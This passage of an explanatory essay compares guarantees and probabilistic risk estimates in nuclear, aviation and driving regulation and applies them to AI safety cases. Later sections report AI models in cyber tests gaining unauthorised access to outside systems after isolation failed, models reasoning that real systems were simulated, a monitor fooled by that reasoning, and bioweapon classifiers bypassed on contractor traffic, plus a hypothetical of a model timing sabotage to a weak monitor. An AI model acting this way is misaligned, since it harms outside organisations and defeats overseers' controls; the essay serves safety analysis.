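So probabilities help to set the limits of the region the guarantee covers, even though the guarantee doesn't use them within it. Answering a question after presenting the paper, Cunningham said that American regulators had likewise chosen the sizes of earthquakes and pipe breaks that plants were designed for partly by how likely they seemed at the time. Two engineers who disagree about whether a fault happens once in 50,000 years or once in 200,000 could therefore disagree about whether the plant has to withstand it. Under the British guide, inspectors should treat the thresholds as approximate and look for "cliff edges", where a fault just outside the design basis would have much worse consequences than one just inside.

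The guide applies a second threshold to combinations of failures, typically about one in 10 million a year at high-hazard plants. Suppose a fault happens once in 100 years, and the safety system that deals with it fails once in every 10,000 times it has to work. The combination happens at a rate of

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million a year,

which is above the threshold. The operator must therefore show that the plant can survive the combination, usually by adding a second safety system that works in a different way. If the fault happened only once in 50,000 years, the combination would occur about once in 500 million years, and one highly reliable system would normally be enough. In practice, British operators follow a simple rule and provide two different systems for any fault more frequent than once in 1,000 years.

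An operator can't avoid the second system by claiming that the first almost never fails. The regulator's principles say that nobody should claim a chance lower than 1 in 100,000 that similar components will all fail together when needed, and according to the guide, even 1 in 10,000 is hard to support. Those figures are for simple equipment, and the guide calls for more modest claims about complex or new systems, including those that software controls.

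### Why regulators added probabilistic analysis

The older method dealt with faults one at a time and didn't add up the risk from all of them. It also didn't establish how safe a plant was if its safety systems failed to work as designers assumed. This gap became a public issue in the United States after tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling systems might be inadequate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, tried to keep the results from the public and Congress. As the controversy grew, a senator asked the commission for a numerical estimate of reactor risk.

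The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors. It combined failure rates for individual pieces of equipment to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged, and found that small coolant leaks and ordinary disturbances to the plant contributed most of the risk.

Three years later, a review committee praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The data were inadequate, and the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause. The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff not to use the results uncritically.

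The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. The Reactor Safety Study had identified that type of accident sequence as a significant contributor to core damage. Investigators then urged the NRC to use probabilistic analysis more, despite its flaws, because it could draw attention to accidents that the design basis neglected. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using it more widely, in a way that "complements the deterministic approach".

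### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

Here is an invented example. A plant loses its connection to the grid once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 1% of the time. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until engineers restore power, but this doesn't work 5% of the time. If the two generators fail independently, this sequence damages the core at a rate of

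0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year,

or once in 2 million years.

Now suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that stops both, such as bad fuel or the same mistake in maintenance. The fault tree then has two routes to losing both generators, a shared failure or two separate ones. The chance is about

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

and the core is damaged at a rate of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in 185,000 years. The risk is almost eleven times higher, although the plant meets the single-failure criterion in both cases. A third identical generator would hardly help if the shared causes stopped that one too. A generator of a different make with its own fuel supply could reduce the risk much more.

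A real assessment adds up many such sequences. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year. Nobody can check these figures directly, because by the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The NRC Office of the Inspector General cites a 1984 review that put the uncertainty in such estimates at about a factor of ten for accidents that start inside the plant, and a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for those that start with earthquakes, fires or floods.

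Analysts can still measure many of the inputs, because generators and pumps fail often enough, across enough plants, to provide useful records. But the total also depends on the structure of the trees, and it omits any accident sequence that nobody thought of. Trimble therefore recommends using the numbers mainly to compare designs and find weak points, and treating the total with caution.

### How three countries divide the work

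In Canadian nuclear regulation, deterministic analysis is the main way to show that radiation doses stay within limits for all accidents in the design basis, and probabilistic analysis is the main way to show that a plant meets its safety goals, which also cover accidents beyond the design basis (Hessel, 2010, *Blending deterministic and probabilistic arguments in the regulatory decision making*). The United States and Britain have similar arrangements, but their safety goals differ. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the current figures.

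| Country | Example of a numerical goal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A person living near a plant has no more than a 5-in-10-million chance a year of prompt death from a reactor accident | A goal, not a limit |
| United Kingdom | A person off site has no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of death, and ideally no more than 1 in a million | New plants should meet at least the first figure; the second is an objective |
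| Canada | A new plant has a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years | An objective |

An NRC policy paper quotes the original American goal, which was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The goal's figure of 5 in 10 million a year is therefore consistent with a background risk of accidental death of about 1 in 2,000 a year. Because deaths are hard to calculate, the NRC usually works with substitutes, such as a core damage rate below 1 in 10,000 a year. The commission has said that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

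In *Review of Probabilistic Acceptance Criteria and their Relation to Radiological Acceptance Criteria*, Hellström (2024) compared nuclear rules in more than a dozen countries and found that limits inside the design basis apply to each event separately, while limits for worse accidents usually apply to their total frequency. Suppose a plant has ten possible accident sequences, each of which would cause a large release once in 2 million years. Each sequence would meet a limit of once in a million years, but together they would cause a large release once in 200,000 years, so the plant would fail if the same limit applied to the total.

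Probabilities also help regulators decide which problems to address first. Cunningham describes a concern that debris from a broken pipe could block the emergency cooling of American reactors. NRC staff proposed settling it quickly for breaks of up to 14 inches, which were more likely, and allowing more time for larger ones, though plants still had to withstand both.

US nuclear regulation is moving towards greater use of probabilities. The NRC's Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes that applicants can choose whether to use it. Perkins Coie explains that those who do must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic risk evaluation or a mixture of the two, instead of relying on standard rules such as single-failure assumptions, as in the past.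 Part 53 keeps a dose limit for design-basis accidents. For other accidents, the text in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth* forbids a safety analysis from relying on one design feature, human action or procedure alone, "no matter how robust", so a very low estimated failure rate is not enough to justify a single safeguard.

### Two requirements for airliners

Aviation regulators apply a guarantee and a probability limit to the same event. American and European rules for large airliners require catastrophic system failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to be extremely improbable. In official guidance, this means a chance of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The rules also require that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause such a failure.

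The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. When regulators developed it, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of one serious accident in 10 million flight hours from all system failures together. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which allowed each failure to occur once in a billion flight hours.

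Neither requirement is adequate alone. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a valve will fail and cause a crash once in 10 billion flight hours, well within the numerical target of 10⁻⁹ an hour. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers missed something and the true rate is once in 100,000 hours, the expected rate is about 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred times the target. The single-failure rule requires the manufacturer to add a second safeguard, so that even if the calculation is wrong, the valve's failure alone won't cause a crash.

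Two very unreliable valves, on the other hand, would satisfy the single-failure rule. If each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, both would fail during the same one-hour flight about once in a million flights, which is a thousand times more often than the numerical target allows.

Hidden faults can undermine both requirements. If a backup valve has been stuck unnoticed for months, the aircraft is only one fault away from a crash. The rules therefore also restrict designs in which a hidden fault and one further fault would together be catastrophic. Where manufacturers can't practically avoid such a design, they must keep the chance of the hidden fault to 1 in 1,000 or less and show that the second fault is unlikely too.

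This approach depends on engineers recognising which failures are catastrophic. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated that malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly, so the strictest requirements did not apply. The malfunction contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

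Regulators ask manufacturers to develop software under a strictly controlled process, with the most demanding reviews and tests for software whose failure could be catastrophic. They don't ask for proof of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate, because testing cannot establish one that low. The process supports confidence in the software but doesn't measure its failure rate. It also relies on engineers tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the learned weights in a neural network.

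### A safe distance between cars

Road vehicles meet far more varied situations than reactors or airliners. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a way to give guarantees despite this. It was written by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns rules of careful driving into formulas. An RSS car keeps a safe distance, doesn't cut in recklessly, gives way when it should, allows for what it can't see, and avoids a crash if it can do so without causing another.

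The rule for following another car shows how the formulas work. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates throughout that time. It then brakes at no less than a certain rate until it stops. Let v be the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b the braking that the rear car guarantees, and c the hardest braking of the front car. The safe distance is

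d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the distance it needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For example, let both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. Let the response time be half a second, the rear car's greatest acceleration 2 metres per second squared and its guaranteed braking 4, and the front car's hardest braking 8. Before responding, the rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and reaches 26 metres per second. It then needs 26²/8 = 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25²/16 = 39.1 metres. The safe distance is

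12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 metres.

The rear car is never slower than the front one during this manoeuvre, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If the gap starts above 58.2 metres, the cars don't touch. Like the proof for the warehouse cart, this proof covers any driving software that obeys the rule. It also depends heavily on the assumed braking.

| Hardest braking of front car (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking of rear car (m/s²) | Safe distance |
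|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 15.9 m |
| 8 | 6 | 30.0 m |
| 8 | 4 | 58.2 m |
| 10 | 4 | 66.0 m |

Pessimistic assumptions make the car leave a large gap, which other drivers will keep filling, while optimistic ones leave more situations outside the region the guarantee covers. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, a car 58.2 metres behind that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared will hit it at about 64 kilometres per hour. If the car behind can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it will stop about 3 metres short.

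RSS guarantees only that a car should never cause a crash, as the model defines blame. Another driver can still run into it. The guarantee also assumes that the car correctly detects its surroundings. For detection errors, the Mobileye researchers return to statistics and propose combining separate sensing systems, each of which needs much less testing than the combination would. This works only if the systems rarely fail together. That is more plausible for cameras and radar, which have different weaknesses, than for two copies of one AI model, but it still needs testing.

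### The statistical route

The Mobileye researchers wanted a formal model partly because proving safety through test driving seemed impractical. They aimed for one death per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the rate for human drivers, and estimated that they would need about 30 billion miles of driving to support that claim. A developer might also have to repeat the driving after each software change.

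Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation had made a similar point in *Driving to Safety* (2016), with a lower target. The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

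Large commercial fleets have changed that calculation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported about 96 million miles without a human driver through June 2025 and about 127 million through September. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take a little over two years. It also reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

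That is strong evidence about crashes that injure people, which are common enough to count, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the old national rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of having no deaths. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, whereas Waymo drove mostly on city streets. The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, because many drivers don't report minor crashes to the police.

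Waymo's miles were driven by several versions of its software, so they don't measure the failure rate of the latest version. But they include real weather, real pedestrians and situations that no engineer wrote down. An RSS proof covers every braking manoeuvre within its assumptions but can't show how often those assumptions fail. Crash records can help show that, but only after enough people have been exposed to the risk of travelling in or near the cars.

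### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Under it, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a slower car that cuts in ahead, the regulation turns "preventable" into a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps a steady speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision when it enters the lane is greater than

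w/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where w is the difference between the two cars' speeds in metres per second.

The formula allows a 0.35-second delay, then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the difference in speed is 10 metres per second, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must therefore avoid hitting a car that cuts in 13 metres ahead, but this rule doesn't require it to avoid one that cuts in 8 metres ahead, though it must still try to reduce the harm.

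This threshold serves the same purpose as the edge of a nuclear design basis, but it depends on what a vehicle can physically do rather than on how often an event happens. Room to brake determines whether a cut-in is inside the region, however rare or common the cut-in is. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence that collisions outside the region will be acceptably rare.

Regulators could not write a formula for every situation faced by a car that drives itself everywhere. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, and monitoring of the cars on the road. This approach is closer to Britain's regulation of nuclear plants, where the operator must make the safety argument and the regulator judges it.

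### What AI developers could borrow

All these regimes use guarantees for events that engineers can foresee and describe, and estimates for much of what remains. Both methods depend on knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. Nuclear engineers know how water removes heat from fuel, and have decades of failure records for pumps and generators. Car makers can measure how hard a car brakes on a wet road. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a language model will deceive its users, and no stable failure rate, because each new model may behave differently from the last.

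Event trees are much less reliable for AI than for reactors. A developer can draw the branches, such as a model attempting sabotage, a monitor missing it and staff failing to respond, and can measure how often the monitor misses staged attempts. But the developer has far less evidence about how likely the model is to attempt sabotage. Unlike a diesel generator at a nuclear plant, the model may also choose to act when the monitor is weakest.

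The single-failure criterion is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require failure rates. A developer can assume that the model is hostile, remove each safeguard in turn and check whether the remaining ones still keep the loss below the limit. The prefunded account for supplier payments would fail this test because one mistake by the person who checks payments is enough to push the loss past the limit.

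The company could fix this by having two people independently check each payment before it replaces the money. Then one careless checker could no longer break the limit alone. But if both checkers rely on the same AI-written summary of the invoices, one error in it could mislead them both.

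## Failed assumptions and doubt about the argument itself

A guarantee with a correct proof can still fail, because the proof covers only outcomes inside the region. People often learn that they have left the region only after something has gone wrong.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission in the 1960s to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the plant's design basis included a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the height of a wave that had reached that coast from Chile in 1960. TEPCO later raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and in 2009 to 6.1. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high towards the plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

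The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, seawater flooded generators and switchboards, and twelve of the thirteen generators stopped supplying power. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

Each reactor had at least two generators, so the plant could cope if one didn't start. The flood disabled all but one of the thirteen at the same time. The remaining generator used air instead of seawater for cooling and stood in a separate building on higher ground. It kept running and supplied reactors 5 and 6, which survived.

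In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that if an earthquake like one that had struck further north in 1896 happened off Fukushima, a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. The company treated the result as provisional and asked for more study. A reviewer could have checked every step of the analysis for a 6.1-metre wave and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the choice of earthquakes.

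British nuclear inspectors drew several lessons from the accident. In *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles*, Thompson, Allmark and colleagues (2015) expect most of a site's risk from natural hazards to come from events worse than the design level. A good guarantee should have this result, since the plant withstands everything milder. They therefore want operators to show that the plant survives the design level and also to find the level at which it would fail.

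Suppose two plants are both designed for a flood level that is exceeded, on average, once in 10,000 years. The first plant fails if the water rises above that level. The second has enough margin to survive any flood up to the 100,000-year level. Their guarantees are identical, but floods damage the first plant ten times as often. If an industry has 50 independent sites designed to this standard and operates them for 40 years, the chance that at least one site has a flood above its design level is about 18%.

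### Tests without the promised isolation

AI developers often rely on isolation when they test dangerous abilities. A model with no connection to the outside world can't damage anything there. This guarantee has B = 0 for outside systems and a region that includes every possible behaviour of the model, but it applies only while the model stays isolated.

In some cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models, the assumption that the test environment was isolated from the internet was false. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

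The false assumption also weakened the other safeguards. Developers normally run such tests without the cyber safeguards that protect released models, because they want to measure what the model can do and expect isolation to contain it. The models had also been given a reason to treat real systems as imitations. Anthropic at first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless.

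To see how newer models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated copy of one of the tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems. Even so, a developer couldn't count on these models to stop themselves when isolation fails.

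Anthropic's first search for failures covered only the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but missed a set of records that also involved internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that was outside the runs it had first searched. The company then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious.

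A tester can check a test environment's isolation with much less effort than a model's intentions. Before each run, a program inside the environment can try to reach a harmless outside address, and the test can start only if the attempt fails. This would catch a connection that someone had left open, though it doesn't prove that every route is closed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and that it is building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

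### Traffic that bypassed the classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block requests for help with biological weapons. A safety case could include a measurement of how many harmful requests these classifiers miss, but that measurement would not cover conversations that never pass through them.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, based on the company's risk report, that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often without checks that could have stopped someone intent on misuse. A setting meant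 for internal use had switched off the blocking and recording of suspicious conversations, so the usual reviews had no record of them to examine.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and staff had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises and 62 did not. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

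That is fairly reassuring about what happened, but the review covered only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations. All 30 were clean, which at 95% confidence still allows for problems in up to about 9% of the group. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic, quoted in The Next Web, says the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms, and the company has since changed its February rating from very low to low. Mowshowitz thinks such unknown issues are the right thing to worry about, and adds that these mistakes often last a long time and affect a great deal of traffic.

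A simple calculation shows how a bypass can outweigh good screening. Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of the harmful requests they see, and 2% of harmful requests never reach them. The share that gets through is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%.

Halving the classifiers' miss rate would lower this to 2.49%, while halving the bypass rate would lower it to 1.99%. If attackers knew about the bypass, they would all use it, and the classifiers' miss rate would no longer matter.

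### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied the same arithmetic to safety arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates that a disaster has some tiny probability, the figure is really the probability of disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound, and write ¬A for "not A". Then

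P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

The first term uses the expert's figure. The second covers everything that could be wrong with the argument, which Ord and colleagues divide into flaws in the underlying theory, the model of the problem and the calculation. One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers thought one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. They were wrong, and the yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times their prediction.

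Suppose a developer claims that the risk of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in the argument. That is a generous figure for a long argument about a new technology. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to get a sense of how often scientific arguments go wrong, and they conclude that a chance of about one in a thousand is far from pessimistic. If the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is wrong, the total risk is

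10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the developer did more calculations and lowered the claimed risk to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1%. The total depends mostly on how likely the disaster is if the argument fails.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Total risk | Compared with the claimed 10⁻⁹ |
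|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion | Twice |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | The same |

The same formula applies to guarantees. Let X be a loss above the limit B, and count a guarantee as sound only if its reasoning is valid and its assumptions are true. Then P(X|A) is zero and only the second term remains. With the same 1 in 1,000 chances, the total falls from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. Replacing a one-in-a-billion estimate with a guarantee therefore barely reduces the total by itself. The guarantee is better if its argument is less likely to be wrong, or if less harm follows when the argument is wrong.

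The assumptions behind a guarantee are often easier to check than those behind an estimate. An auditor, for example, can check the few facts that the prefunded account depends on. The consequences of a failed assumption vary. If the brakes on the warehouse cart are weaker than assumed, the cart hits the wall slowly, but at Fukushima, a tsunami higher than assumed disabled nearly everything. An estimate can also fail more gently than a guarantee. If a pump breaks down twice as often as its records suggest, the calculated risk through that pump is only about twice as high.

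One objection to the formula is that it doesn't supply P(X|¬A). If an argument turns out to be worthless, we go back to what we believed before we heard it, and for many disasters that was already a tiny probability. For example, an error in a proof that a new toaster won't start a pandemic wouldn't be alarming. The objection is right, and it explains why the last two rows of the table are so different from the first. But it is less reassuring for advanced AI, because informed people's estimates of the background risk differ by several orders of magnitude.

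Nuclear regulators use the term "practically eliminated" in a way that allows for both kinds of doubt. Thompson and colleagues explain that an operator can claim to have practically eliminated a severe accident by showing either that it is physically impossible, which can be difficult, or that it is extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". The second option requires both a low probability and separate grounds for trusting that probability. Inspectors are also supposed to assess each claim individually, because knowledge of extreme physical conditions is limited.

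A developer can also offer two arguments for the same conclusion. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think that it couldn't produce a dangerous black hole, and they also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years.

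### A backup that may be perfect

Two safeguards often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is usually a mistake. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) describes a case where multiplying two probabilities is justified. In this case, either of two channels can prevent an accident. The first is an ordinary channel that sometimes fails, and the second is simple enough that it may have no faults.

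Let p be the chance that the ordinary channel fails on a random demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act. Let q be the chance that the second channel is imperfect. An accident needs both channels to fail, and a perfect channel never fails, so

P(accident on a demand) ≤ P(first fails and second is imperfect) = p × q.

The inequality rests on the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the second channel is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. Any fault in it was there before the demand arrived, so a hard demand makes the first channel more likely to fail without changing whether the second has a fault.

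For example, suppose a reactor's main shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, a figure that about 3,000 successful tests would support at 95% confidence. A much simpler backup has been verified, and engineers put the chance that it has a fault at 1%. The chance that both fail on a demand is at most

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. The engineers still have to defend the 1%, which tests alone can't establish.

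The result requires a "perfect" channel to do the right thing on every demand it will meet, so a program that correctly implements the wrong requirements doesn't count. It also requires each channel to be able to prevent the accident alone. If the backup can cause harm by acting when it shouldn't, such as by shutting down an engine in flight, engineers need a separate estimate of that risk.

The values of p and q are also uncertain, and the same misunderstanding could make both too low. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for doubts that affect both channels, and assuming the worst if those doubts are justified. The limit becomes

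C + (1 − C) × p × q.

If C is only 1 in 10,000, the limit in the example rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. The shared doubt then accounts for about 90% of the total, much as doubt about the argument did in Ord and colleagues' formula.

Repeated use doesn't make a fault in the backup more likely, as with the aircraft software that was probably free of faults. Over 10,000 demands, the chance of at least one accident could approach 1%, but more demands can't raise it above 1%.

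In AI testing, isolation is a good candidate for the possibly perfect channel, and a monitor for the ordinary one. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 100 attempts to attack an outside system, and a test environment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an open connection. Each attempt then has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past both.

Anthropic's incidents show how this calculation can go wrong. When Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nothing real was at stake.

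That monitor relied on the same assumption as the isolation. Letting a simulated attack through is harmless while the isolation works, but if the isolation fails, the monitor may let a real one through. Its miss rate could average 1 in 100 across all tests and still be close to 100% in the few tests with an open connection, so the risk would be nearer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100,000. A monitor that blocked every connection to an address outside an approved list, regardless of any assumption about it, would avoid this shared failure.

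### Putting a number on confidence

Doubt about an argument can outweigh the risk calculated from it, so a safety case could include an estimate of that doubt. Barrett and colleagues tried to produce one for part of the cyberattack template, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The part they examined has seven components, all of which must be right for its conclusion to hold.

They combined the components in two ways. One adds up the doubts, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can't be more than the sum of the chances for each. This works even if the components depend on each other. The other multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that they are independent. With 99.3% confidence in every component, the results are

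1 − 7 × 0.7% = 95.1% and 0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%.

So even 95% confidence in a small fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. A full safety case is much longer. With 70 components at 99.3% each, multiplying the confidences gives 61% overall, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 51%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find it very hard to justify 99.3% confidence in any component that involves judgement about the future.

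They point out that it might help to structure the case differently, with two independent arguments for a claim, either of which would be enough. If confidence in each argument is 90%, confidence in the claim is 99%.

Low confidence in a safety argument also does not necessarily mean high risk, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. Suppose confidence in the argument is 95% and, if the argument is wrong, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The doubt then adds 5% × 0.1%, or 1 in 20,000, to the risk of a catastrophe. This would meet the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, but if the figures cover one year, it is 500 times the threshold of one in 10 million a year that Buhl and colleagues suggest.

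Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the numbers for individual components with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. They replace the experts with language models so that other people can repeat the process and read the reasoning. This makes the figures easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate, because copies of a model that all overlook the same problem will agree with each other, and will probably agree again when the process is repeated.

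Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA criticised numerical methods for measuring confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that the methods' proponents usually supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, and rarely with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They then constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough to put into service.

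Averaging confidence figures looks reasonable but can mislead. Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, with 99% confidence that nine are under control and no evidence about the tenth. The average is about 89%, which might look acceptable, but the system is only as safe as its protection against the tenth hazard. Multiplying the same figures would give zero, so the result depends on the choice of formula.

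Barrett and colleagues largely accept that credible figures are hard to get, but reply that trying to produce them still improves a safety case, because it makes the developer examine each component and look for reasons it might be wrong. They also propose using rough figures to decide which doubts to tackle first, based on how likely each doubt is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

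For this purpose the figures don't have to be very accurate. If a developer has 20% doubt about one component and roughly 0.7% doubt about each of the other six, the first should get attention even if every figure is wrong by a factor of three. The total might be useless as a measure of safety, but the developer could still use the figures to decide where to work. This is consistent with Graydon and Holloway's criticism, which is of relying on the total to decide whether to release a system.

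Ranking doubts helps only with those that someone has already identified. In February 2026, Anthropic could not have given a low confidence score to the screening of its feedback platforms, because nobody had included those platforms in the assessment. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from outside the company also examine the safety case, with the explicit job of finding flaws.

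## What AI laws require and what persuades a regulator

Outside reviewers can find flaws in a safety case, but usually only a regulator can stop a company that ignores them. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for the most capable AI models since 2 August 2026, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. These rules mostly require developers to estimate risks, or to write down a safety procedure and follow it. The European rules also require some fixed security measures. None of the rules requires developers to guarantee that harm will stay below a limit.

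### Estimates and margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that supplies the detail. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

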